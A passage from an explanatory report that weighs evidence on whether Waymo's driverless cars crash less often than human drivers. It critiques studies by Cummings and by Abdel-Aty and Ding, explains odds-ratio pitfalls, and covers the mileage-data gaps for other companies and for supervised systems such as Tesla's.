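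Serious-injury crashes provide indirect evidence about deaths, because Waymo's category "serious injury or worse" includes them. Waymo's published rates imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval runs from an 85% to a 99% reduction. At most about three crashes were fatal, unless some are missing because Waymo couldn't obtain the police report. The fleet is therefore unlikely to be much deadlier than human drivers on the same streets, but these figures can't show how much less deadly it is.

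### Comparisons that favour human drivers

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, has reached much less favourable conclusions. In Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, a podcast interview from early 2025, the host said that Cummings's 2024 analysis found that Waymo's cars and human Uber and Lyft drivers crashed at about six times the rate of ordinary drivers. Cummings accepted the figure and said she suspected that ride-hail drivers crash so often because they have to keep checking their phones for new jobs.

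That explanation can't apply to a driverless car. If both groups have similarly high rates, the cause is more likely something they share, such as busy city streets or a broader definition of a crash than the one applied to ordinary drivers.

Such choices can reverse a result. Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo. If they had included the 78% of incidents they excluded, the rate would have been roughly 5.8, which is above the human rate of 4.06. It would have been three times the human rate if that rate counted crashes rather than crashed vehicles. A fleet with fewer injury crashes can therefore easily appear to crash more often than human drivers. Cummings's figure isn't necessarily wrong, though, because her analysis may have used different data and corrections.

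Cummings also said that Waymo would have to drive at least 250 million miles before anyone could compare it with human drivers. That is a sensible minimum for comparing death rates, and almost exactly the figure calculated above. Injury crashes are hundreds of times as common as deaths, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles. Waymo passed 250 million miles in 2026.

In 2023, Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that self-driving cars appeared to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. She did not say which companies' cars the figure covered. Early test cars often stopped abruptly or drove hesitantly, and human drivers ran into them from behind. In the IIHS result, other vehicles hit Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. This result is better evidence about Waymo's fleet because it is newer and compares cars in the same places and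 years.

### Dusk and turning

Abdel-Aty and Ding reported that crashes of automated cars were 5.25 times as likely as crashes of human-driven cars at dawn or dusk, and twice as likely during a turn. The dawn and dusk result seems to fit cameras' trouble with low sun. But the study compares kinds of crashes, not crashes per mile.

One study matched each of 548 crashes of Level 4 cars in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at or near the same place, on the same day of the week and at a similar time, to find which features distinguished the automated crashes. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 1.99 for turning (1.42 to 2.78). It was 0.34 for rain, which means that rain was less typical of the automated crashes.

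Automated cars can have an odds ratio above 1 for a condition and still crash less often in it than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes over some distance, 50 of them at dusk, while automated cars have 100 over the same distance, 10 of them at dusk. The odds ratio for dusk is about 2.1, although the automated cars have 80% fewer crashes at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding's method therefore cannot support their statement that automated cars crash more frequently in these conditions.

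The dusk result is also fragile. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding report that only 14 of the 548 automated crashes (2.55%) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of the human crashes. The shares for turning were almost equal, at 10.8% and 10.5%. The higher odds therefore appear only after the matching and the adjustment for other features, such as the type of crash.

It is also unclear how much of this concerns driverless operation. The crashes date from before July 2023, when many of the cars were test vehicles with a person at the wheel. In the wider dataset that person was often driving, including in 72% of the cases where a Level 4 car ran into the back of another vehicle. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024) quotes an outside expert, Luis Ignacio Hojas, who criticises the study for not describing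 the systems in detail. The study's full dataset also includes 1,001 crashes of cars with driver assistance, but the results for dusk and turning do not use them.

Later evidence on turning suggests the opposite. Jang also compared the mix of crashes, but used only driverless operation from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definition of a reportable crash. Jang cautions that the two studies are not directly comparable. But driverless vehicles also had fewer crashes per mile overall, so they must have had fewer of these turning crashes per mile, which is consistent with Waymo's 96% reduction at intersections. No comparable study has settled the question of dusk, and Waymo's figures do not separate crashes by light conditions.

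### Other companies and supervised systems

Waymo's results apply only to its own fleet. Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage, and IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Of the 159 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 50 involved Cruise, 10 Amazon's Zoox and 10 other companies. Without those companies' mileage, nobody can tell whether these numbers are high or low.

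Limited evidence suggests that crash rates differ between driverless fleets. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco, using mileage that the companies had reported to California regulators. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's, although both fleets drove in the same city with cameras, lidar and radar. The comparison covers only about a million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million Cruise miles. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), so no further Cruise mileage will be available to extend the comparison.

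Jang's method needs no mileage data and can include every company, but it shows only what kinds of crashes the cars have. Waymo's crashes still dominate the data. One common way of identifying driverless crashes in the federal data selects 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, because Cruise filled in the form differently.

Supervised systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving need a different comparison, because the driver may catch the software's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software alone would cause 100 crashes over some distance and the driver prevents 90 of them. The 10 recorded crashes may be fewer than a person driving alone would have had, but they don't measure how safe the software is without a driver. Conversely, good software can make drivers so inattentive that they miss its rare mistakes.

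NHTSA also collects crash reports for driver assistance, but these reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate, and they may omit some crashes because of gaps in Tesla's data. A fair comparison would also have to account for which roads the cars drove on. Abdel-Aty and Ding note that driver assistance is mainly for highways, where there are usually fewer crashes per mile than in cities but they happen at higher speeds.

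Even for Waymo, the current reporting system may not keep up. Teoh and colleagues had to read the crash descriptions by hand, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS wants better national data on mileage and crashes so that researchers can check each company's record without relying on what it chooses to publish.
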